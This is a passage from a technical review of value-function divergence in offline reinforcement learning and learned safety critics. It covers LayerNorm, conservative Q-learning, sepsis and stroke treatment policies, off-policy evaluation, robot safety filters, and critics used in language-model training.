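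In tests that varied the discount factor, runs with a positive SEEM went on to produce values above a million. With a two-layer network and plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts that the inverse of the value falls linearly to zero at a definite time. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 of one run predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network failed there. With the Adam optimiser and three layers, the values grew as the cube of time, as predicted.

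These predictions are unusually exact for a deep network, but they are less useful as a warning than they sound. The line that predicted the collapse came from a run that was already diverging. In the plots of individual runs, SEEM surged at the same time as the values. The analysis also leaves out slowly updated target networks and policy constraints, both common in practical offline methods.

### What layer normalisation fixes

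The analysis suggested making distant inputs affect each other less. In an ordinary ReLU network, the kernel between an input and a scaled-up copy of it grows in proportion to the scale, so updates at recorded actions can have their largest effects far outside the data. Yue and colleagues argue informally that LayerNorm keeps the kernel bounded. In their tests, LayerNorm kept SEEM low and the values stable, while networks with weight decay or dropout behaved much like the unmodified network.

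On six maze tasks, adding LayerNorm to Diffusion-QL raised the average score of the last ten checkpoints from 29.6 to 80.8. The unmodified method's best checkpoints had averaged 75.4, so training had often reached a good policy and then made it worse. A researcher with a simulator can test the checkpoints and go back to the best one, but a hospital would have to identify it without trying the policies on patients.

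LayerNorm also helped when data were scarce. With a random 1% of the records from nine robot tasks, it raised the total score of one method from 50 to 300 and that of another from 70 to 228. With all the records, it made little difference.

Later experiments confirm that LayerNorm limits the growth of value estimates, but they don't show that the resulting estimates are safe to act on. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the recorded actions with those the trained critic rated highest. On one dataset, recorded actions averaged 62% of the maximum possible size, while the highest-rated actions averaged 95% without LayerNorm and 94% with it. Results were similar on three other datasets, where the highest-rated actions averaged 98% or 99%. The critic learned from the recorded next actions, without taking a maximum over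 actions, so the high ratings for extreme actions came from extrapolation alone. The proposed remedy combines LayerNorm with larger rewards and trains the critic to assign the lowest possible value to actions far outside the permitted range.

LayerNorm may also lower returns. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that still collect new data but make four updates per step with very wide networks. On one walking task, 17 of 32 runs without LayerNorm reached the threshold at which the program stops a run as divergent. None of the 32 matching runs with LayerNorm did, but their median return was lower. This result is a reason for caution about Yue and colleagues' description of LayerNorm as free of harmful bias, although it doesn't come from offline learning.

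Bu and colleagues also report a more practical warning sign. In two tasks where only some runs crossed the threshold, the growth of the values by step 15,000 predicted which runs would cross it sooner, ordering pairs of runs correctly about 78% of the time on one task and 98% on the other. A large value alone was a poor signal, since 18 of the 33 runs that were not stopped on the first task ended at or above the lowest value at which another run was stopped.

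Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Less is More* (2026) traces offline collapse to a term in the training loss that links errors at successive states. In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) say that Yue and colleagues (2023) overlooked the internal dynamics of Adam. This criticism is partly unfair, because the 2023 paper has a separate theorem for Adam, though it mainly describes how fast the values grow once they diverge. Qiao and colleagues model Adam's momentum and per-weight step sizes, and derive an exact stability condition for the resulting linear system. For small steps, a sufficient condition has the same form as the SEEM-based one, with the kernel adjusted for Adam's scaling. This sufficient condition also assumes that the kernel and the preferred actions have stopped changing.

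### Pessimism about unrecorded actions

Kumar and colleagues proposed a different reply in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their method lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions, by adding this penalty to the training loss:

α [average Q under the policy − average Q under the recorded actions]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. When values are stored in a table, the penalty lowers each one by α(π/π_β − 1), where π is the policy's probability of taking the action and π_β is the action's frequency in the data. If α is large enough and the policy changes slowly, the method guarantees that the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value. Training then improves a lower bound on the true value, so the agent is less likely to exploit an overestimate.

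In the dose example, suppose α is 0.5, the policy is a softmax with a temperature of 1, and the program adds the penalty to half the mean squared error. By direct calculation, the fitted line slopes slightly downwards and the greedy choice is dose 1, which is worth 5, far better than −50. But the critic estimates 7.9, so the lower bound fails. It fails because the simple formula assumes no approximation error, and a straight line can't both fit the targets and satisfy the penalty. Yue and colleagues also saw values diverge in every method they tried on very small datasets, including conservative Q-learning, whose score LayerNorm raised from 50 to 300.

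Pessimism can also make an agent reject a good action because it is unusual. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that, without approximation error, the underestimate grows with the Pearson χ² divergence between the policy and the recorded behaviour:

Σ (π − π_β)² / π_β

Suppose doctors give treatment A to 90% of similar patients and treatment B to 10%, and B is better by 1 for everyone. For a single decision with α = 0.5, the policy with the highest lower bound gives B to only 19% of patients. Always giving B has a penalty of 4.5, more than four times its benefit. The formula doesn't include the number of patients, so with the same α and the same 90/10 split, the policy would be the same whether B had good results in ten patients or a thousand.

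The same work shows the effect on two simulated walking tasks with mixed expert and random data. The score of conservative Q-learning fell as the proportion of random data rose. Expert actions become rarer as random data is added, so a policy that copies the expert incurs a larger penalty.

### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the best doses. Intensive-care units record thousands of these dosing decisions, which has made sepsis a common test for offline learning.

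The best-known system, the AI Clinician (Komorowski et al., 2018), doesn't use deep Q-learning. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system learned from 17,083 patients' data, split into four-hour blocks, and assigns each patient's condition to one of 750 states. Because the states and doses are discrete, a program can store the values in a table, so the feedback through shared weights that makes a network diverge can't occur.

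A table also has difficulty with rare treatments. With 25 combinations of doses, 750 states require 18,750 entries. Even if every patient contributed 18 blocks, or three days of records, the table would average only about 16 records per entry. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians gave no vasopressors about 85% of the time. At that rate, entries with a vasopressor would average about three records each. Grouping patients into so few states also hides differences between them.

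*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the discrete states with 48 continuous measurements and trained a double DQN on data from 17,898 patients. The network chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards for changes in organ function and blood lactate.

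Raghu and colleagues limited the Q-values by penalising values beyond ±20 in the training loss, and their program also clipped the target network's outputs to that range. They found the clipping useful, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses the model, reports that it stabilised learning. The penalty formula that Raghu and colleagues printed would penalise almost every value, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. The 2024 paper prints a penalty that is zero inside the range.

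These limits resemble the truncated targets described earlier. Even with them, an untested dose could get an estimate of +14 for a patient who is likely to die. The need for limits suggests that unconstrained values caused trouble, but Raghu and colleagues don't report that their values diverged. They tested the policy only on stored records, so the study provides no evidence that divergence harmed a patient.

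The learned policy resembled the doctors' choices except for the sickest patients, for whom Raghu and colleagues had few records. They advised against relying on the policy for these patients.

### Lower mortality when doctors agree

Supporters of these systems often cite mortality figures. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* says that mortality in the AI Clinician's validation data was significantly lower when doctors' doses matched its suggestions, and concludes that such systems far exceed the experience of human clinicians. Raghu and colleagues found a similar pattern for moderately ill patients but called it only an indication that the policy might be valid.

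This pattern can appear even if the doses have no effect. Suppose 800 mildly ill patients get a usual dose and 10% die, while 200 severely ill patients get a high dose and 40% die. A program that always recommends the usual dose will agree with the doctors about the first group and disagree about the second. Mortality is then 10% where they agree and 40% where they disagree, purely because the second group was more ill. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces this problem, but doctors may respond to signs that the records don't contain.

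*Artificial intelligence in health care*, a discussion of accountability and safety, describes the AI Clinician more cautiously, as a proof of concept. Researchers have since used 24 patient scenarios to study how its advice affects doctors' prescriptions. Such a study can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients do better.

### Why off-policy evaluation can miss the error

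Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It can fail, as the dose example shows, so it might not supply the check that an offline critic lacks.

The simplest way to estimate the policy's value is to use the critic's estimate, which is 20 for always choosing dose 4. This can't reveal the critic's error, because the estimate contains that error.

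Importance sampling uses the observed rewards instead, giving each recorded patient a weight. For each decision, it divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, then multiplies these ratios to get the weight. Nobody received dose 4, so every weight is zero and there is nothing to average. Less extreme policies cause a similar problem on long records. If a policy without randomness agrees with the doctor on 80% of decisions, and these agreements are independent, it matches all 18 decisions of a three-day stay for about 1.8% of patients. At 50% agreement, it does so for fewer than four in a million.

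Raghu and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance sampling with a model's predictions:

V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ [r + γV′_DR − Q̂(s, a)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates, V′_DR is the same calculation from the next step, and ρ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action. When the doctor and the policy choose different actions, ρ is zero and only V̂(s) remains. In the dose example, a model that uses the same straight line would again give 20. In initial results, the learned sepsis policy scored higher than the clinicians, but Raghu and colleagues warn that the estimate often depended on the model alone and may be unreliable.

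Fitted Q-evaluation trains a second critic for the fixed policy. Its target uses the policy's next action instead of the highest-valued one, so it no longer selects for overestimates. But the critic still has to extrapolate if the policy chooses unrecorded actions. In the dose example, the second critic's targets are again 1 + 0.8*M* and 2 + 0.8*M*, and it gives the same value of 20. Fitted Q-evaluation can also diverge, as in Kang's version of the two-state example.

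On real records, fitted Q-evaluation can still be much better than the original critic at estimating a policy's value. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested offline methods on data from 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. Across about 450 training runs, the critics' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The critics probably overestimated, but the gap doesn't show that any of them diverged. Importance sampling was unusable because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the nominal one. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies with a correlation of 0.89 to their true order, while the correlation for direct estimates stayed below 0.3.

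Even so, fitted Q-evaluation first gave Rhee a misleading result. With a standard reward based on disability after three months, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only a very strong unrecorded cause could account for this gain.

The reward was part of the problem, because disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, so a high reward may reflect a mild stroke instead of a good treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and used only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. After a similar correction to the deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Rhee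 estimates that the correction may also remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, but the apparent gain fell by 75%.

Rhee criticises three highly cited clinical studies, including the AI Clinician, for not reporting fitted Q-evaluation. However, the AI Clinician study estimated its published gains with weighted importance sampling, not directly from its Q-values, so the overestimation Rhee measured doesn't necessarily apply to them. Rhee's work is a single-author preprint based on one country's registry, and its evaluation checklist still needs testing elsewhere.

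In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning, an offline method, to train a policy for choosing steroid doses on one intensive-care database, then validated it on another. A second database can show whether the policy depends on the details of the first. But the second database also contains only the results of treatments that doctors chose, so it can't directly show what would have happened to the same patients under the learned policy.

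## Learned value functions as safety checks

A critic can also check actions proposed by a policy or a human operator. It blocks an action if the estimated chance of a later failure, such as a fall or a collision, exceeds a limit. Most of these safety critics are neural networks that learn by bootstrapping, so the errors described in earlier sections can affect the safety check itself.

### The recursion and one decision

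Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic with a recursion much like SARSA's. Let I(s) be 1 if the agent has failed in state *s* and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

The next action *a′* comes from the policy after the critic has removed the actions it rates as too risky. If γ is 1, the result is the probability of ever failing, and a lower γ gives less weight to later failures.

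Suppose a walking robot is close to a step, γ is 0.9 and the risk limit is 0.1. Its policy proposes hurrying, which causes an immediate fall with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to a state where the next action has an estimated risk of 0.1. The target is 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.13, so a critic that has learned this value blocks the action. Moving slowly causes a fall with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to an estimated risk of 0.04. Its value is 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04), or about 0.045, so the robot may do this.

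SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, samples several actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. If none remains, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the limit under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, and its training data must cover every state and action the agent meets later. Any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with a probability above the limit, and every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state. They say that they don't make these assumptions in their experiments. The exact critic is the hardest assumption to accept, since function approximation and bootstrapping can both make the critic inexact.

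All the tests were in simulation. The critic was first trained on an easier task, where failures were acceptable, and then served as a safety check while the agent learned a harder one. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits fell in about 1% of the time. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A robot hand dropped a cube less often with the critic but was worse at turning it.

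### Collisions that the critic missed

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) added a separate recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds the limit. The critic learns from recorded failures before the task begins and keeps learning during it. Its last layer keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, and the program uses the higher of two critics' estimates.

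They also tested the method on a physical surgical research robot, which had to guide its tip to a target without touching obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per collision as the next best method. (The count adds 1 to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero.)

In two simulated tasks, a maze and an object-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active in 83% to 98% of the remaining violations, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the critic was the bottleneck there.

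The discount factor explains only part of this. On the physical robot, γ was 0.55 and the limit was 0.05. Even a perfect critic would allow an action certain to cause a collision six steps later, because 0.55⁶ is about 0.028. But it would assign 0.55, eleven times the limit, to an action that leads straight into an obstacle. Unless those collisions were very unlikely when the robot chose its last action, the critic had badly underestimated the risk.

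### Safety as the worst future margin

Another family of safety critics predicts how close the system will come to failure. Let the margin ℓ(s) be positive in safe states and negative after a failure. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, for example. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) }

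A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. This idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. But the equation for this value can have many solutions. If a robot stands still forever with a margin of 1, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the equation suitable for Q-learning by adding a discount factor:

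V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(s′) }

This update is a contraction, so it has only one solution, and the robot standing still now has a value of exactly 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their Q-learning results against exact solutions and applied the approach to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to tasks that also require reaching a goal, and proves convergence under conditions analogous to those for ordinary Q-learning.

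The discount factor can change whether a state is rated safe. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure *k* steps away and −1 from then on. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, this is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, so even an exact solution rates the state as safe. At γ = 0.99, this happens when the failure is 69 or more steps away. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for gaining a contraction by changing the meaning of the original problem, and proposes an alternative. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a safety filter with a discounted critic, treats the critic's output as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because of discounting and approximation error.

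### Tests on physical robots

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, compared one-step targets with targets that include the worst margin observed over many steps, 100 on average in the main version. They trained the critics in simulation, then applied them to recordings of a physical humanoid robot while people pushed it or threw balls at it. The table gives the share of states rated safe among those in which the robot had failed or was about to:

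| Test | One-step targets | Multi-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulation | 49% | 0.2% |
| Moving obstacles, simulation | 60% | 6% |
| Balance on flat ground, physical robot | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, physical robot | 72% | 31% |

Less bootstrapping helped in every test. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how slowly information spreads with one-step targets, since each update moves information about a failure back by only one step. Longer training might have improved the one-step critic, so these results don't show that it had converged to wrong values. The gap between simulation and the physical robot matters more for deployment. On flat ground, the better critic's error rate was about a hundred times higher on the robot than in simulation. The critics monitored the robot but never blocked an action.

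Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a critic to override actions on a physical arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The critic learned inside a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions from camera images. They paired it with a policy deliberately trained on unsafe ways of lifting the bag. The overrides reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and most of the remaining spills were small.

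They also compared their filter with SQRL in a simulated task, where an arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. Each row covers 50 runs:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's limit prevented three accidents in 50 runs and stopped the arm from finishing in 33 more. A limit of 0.05 didn't produce an accident rate of 5%, so a developer can't set the limit from the acceptable rate of harm alone.

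The definition of failure matters too. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, with 1,000 simulated episodes per filter. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One designed to also get the robot across often did so, but the robot could still fall on landing. A filter that required the robot to stay safe after landing succeeded much more often, and the physical robot reproduced this behaviour.

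### What bounded estimates leave open

Safety critics can easily combine all three elements of the deadly triad. They often need off-policy data, because a policy that works well produces few failures to learn from. In the recordings from the surgical robot, 649 of 6,000 transitions contained violations, which the experimenters had deliberately caused by steering towards obstacles.

Keeping estimates between 0 and 1 stops them from growing without bound but doesn't make them correct. Suppose the values *w* and 2*w* in the earlier two-state example are risks in an environment where nothing can fail. If γ is 0.9, both states are updated equally, and the risk used in the targets is capped at 1, then by direct calculation any positive *w* converges to 0.54. The critic then assigns a risk of 0.54 to state 1 and the maximum of 1 to state 2, although both are safe, so a robot that relies on it might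 not move at all.

A critic can also hide a danger by converging to the wrong value. Suppose it gives two states the same value. The first never leads to failure and supplies 99% of the data, while the second leads to failure half the time and supplies the other 1%. The shared estimate of failure risk converges to 0.005, a hundredth of the true risk in the second state. This happens even when the training targets are complete observed outcomes, so removing bootstrapping doesn't help.

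### Selecting underestimated risks

Just as Q-learning favours overestimated values, an agent that takes the action with the lowest estimated risk favours underestimated risks.

Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.05, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.019, less than half the true risk. Choosing the action with that estimate does no harm here, since all the actions are equally risky. But if the program also uses the lowest estimate in its targets, the error spreads to earlier states.

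A filter that keeps searching until an action passes has a similar weakness. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 0.15, the limit is 0.1, and the errors are as before. A single action passes by mistake about 0.6% of the time. At least one passes about 6% of the time if the filter examines ten actions, and 46% of the time if it examines a hundred. In a real network, similar actions have similar errors, so a hundred actions provide fewer than a hundred independent chances for a mistake. But some filters search deliberately for actions that the critic accepts, which can lead them to actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, uses gradient descent to find an accepted action close to the proposed one.

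Taking the higher estimate of two critics reduces the bias. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the ten combined estimates averages about 0.037 instead of 0.019. But critics trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is probably smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines a group of critics into a pessimistic estimate and trains them on labels that record whether a simulated four-legged robot stayed up for a fixed number of steps. This method reduced the robot's serious failures.

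### Frozen critics and critics that keep learning

A frozen critic no longer changes, so testers can examine the same function that will later run on the robot. SQRL freezes its critic when it moves to the harder task, while Recovery RL updates its critic after every step.

Updates to a learned critic can keep changing which actions a robot may take, indefinitely. Suppose a robot prefers a ramp, where it falls 30% of the time, to level floor, where it never falls. A critic with one weight, *w*, estimates the risk as 2*w* for the ramp and *w* for the floor. The robot may take only actions whose estimated risk is at most 0.1, so it takes the ramp whenever *w* is at most 0.05.

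While the robot uses the ramp, its falls raise *w* until the critic blocks the ramp. The robot then walks on the floor without falling, which lowers *w* until the critic allows the ramp again. With a step size of 0.01, one fall raises the ramp's estimate from 0.1 to 0.136, and about 30 decisions to walk on the floor bring it back to 0.1. If the step size is small, the robot takes the ramp about one time in nine and falls in about 3% of its decisions. The estimate for the ramp stays near 0.1, a third of the true risk. This is chattering, and here it changes the robot's behaviour after someone has approved it. A tester who examined the critic just after a fall would see it block the ramp.

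With a separate estimate for each action, the estimate for the ramp would rise above the limit and stay there, because the robot would stop taking the ramp. A larger network might also separate the actions, but it can forget what it has learned. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this catastrophic forgetting as one reason it is hard to guarantee safety during learning.

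Freezing the critic also has drawbacks. SQRL's critic estimated the risk of running at 0.3 metres per second, and SQRL then used it to supervise a robot learning to run at 0.4. Its estimates relied on the robot continuing to behave as it had before. On the object-lifting task, though, freezing the critic and recovery policy during use harmed Recovery RL's performance much less than omitting their initial training. A reasonable compromise is to collect data during use, retrain offline and test each new version before installing it.

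### Checks before deployment

The simplest check compares the estimates with the largest possible return. A risk can't lie outside 0 to 1, and a state's worst future margin can't exceed its present margin. A violation proves the critic is wrong, but the check doesn't detect the error when a dangerous action has an estimated risk of 0.01.

Testers can also compare predictions with observed outcomes, for example by checking whether actions with a predicted risk of 5% lead to failure 5% of the time. The robot never takes the actions that the filter blocks, so its operating records can't show whether the risk estimates for those actions are right. Comparing total failures can also miss large errors that affect only a few decisions. Suppose a critic correctly assigns a risk of 0.001 to 9,990 decisions but assigns 0.01 to ten decisions with a true risk of 0.3. It predicts about 10 failures, and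 about 13 occur on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even 1,000 episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 0.3%.

Training from several random seeds shows whether the result depends on the starting weights, and testing successive checkpoints can expose oscillation. However, runs can agree and still be wrong. On Young and Sutton's worst-case problem, Q-learning converged to the inferior policy even from random starting values, because every run used the same misleading features. Checkpoint tests can also miss a slow cycle if they cover only part of it.

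Rarely visited states need separate tests because they contribute little to an average. Testers can start the robot near obstacles, push it or change the ground, but these tests find errors only in situations that someone thinks to try. It is hard to predict whether a critic will rate unfamiliar states as too safe or too unsafe. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that had never turned right, the critic wrongly rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous case, in which safety estimates were too optimistic because a world model, outside its data, predicted that a robot would jump from a failure to a safe state.

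Formal verification can cover every state in a region, including those that no test visits. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an automated logic solver to prove bounds on a learned value function, and demonstrates the method on a double integrator, a system with only a position and a velocity. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) verifies value functions for nine common control tasks. These systems are much simpler than a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom and a camera. A proof also applies only to the mathematical model of the system, so it may not hold if a motor is worn or a sensor is faulty.

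An independent fallback limits the damage when the critic is wrong. Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and put a supervisory controller above it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares two kinds of filter on simulated tasks. The filter that simulated the consequences of actions had no safety violations, but this kind needs a trustworthy simulator. The filter that relied on a learned value function reduced violations without eliminating them. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) pairs a robot that keeps learning during use with a separate high-assurance controller, and reports that the robot's state stayed within defined safety limits.

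A fallback isn't independent if it learned from the critic it is supposed to back up. The version of Recovery RL on the surgical robot trained its recovery policy to minimise the critic's estimate, so the two shared errors. The recovery policy also took control only when the critic raised an alarm, and no alarm preceded the recorded collisions. An independent fallback needs its own trigger and must act while failure is still avoidable.

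### Critics in language-model training

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Whether the counterexamples apply depends on how the training method estimates value.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Correct answers are 0.75 above it and incorrect ones 0.25 below. GRPO calculates these differences from the rewards of finished answers, without bootstrapping, so the value-divergence examples don't apply.

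Using older data doesn't change this by itself. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and lists off-policy value functions as future work. Adding a bootstrapped value function to that method would combine all three parts of the triad.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a critic on the model's own recent answers. The amount of bootstrapping depends on the parameter λ, as in TD(λ). At λ = 1 with no discounting, the critic learns from the final reward alone. In long answers, a λ slightly below 1 can mean a lot of bootstrapping. At λ = 0.95, for example, a reward 100 tokens away has a direct weight of only about 0.6% in the target, and the critic's own estimates supply most of the rest. The data are close to on-policy, which removes one source of divergence,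 but the approximator is nonlinear and the policy keeps changing.

Other methods minimise a Bellman error without a separate critic. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that a critic adds substantial overhead, and shows that a group-relative update is equivalent to an objective from Yuan and colleagues that minimises the Bellman error over a whole answer. When such a method sums the errors along an answer, the values of the intermediate states cancel. Baird's residual gradient method is limited by its need for two independent next states. This need doesn't arise in plain text generation, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. It could arise if the model talks to users or uses tools with unpredictable results.

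The counterexamples would apply most directly to a language model trained by one-step Q-learning on stored conversations. The critic would have to rate tokens that nobody had written in those contexts, just as an offline medical critic has to rate doses that nobody gave. A classifier that screens finished answers using fixed labels is not trained on its own estimates. But if a developer generates a hundred answers and publishes the one with the lowest risk score, the developer will still tend to pick answers whose risk the classifier has underestimated.
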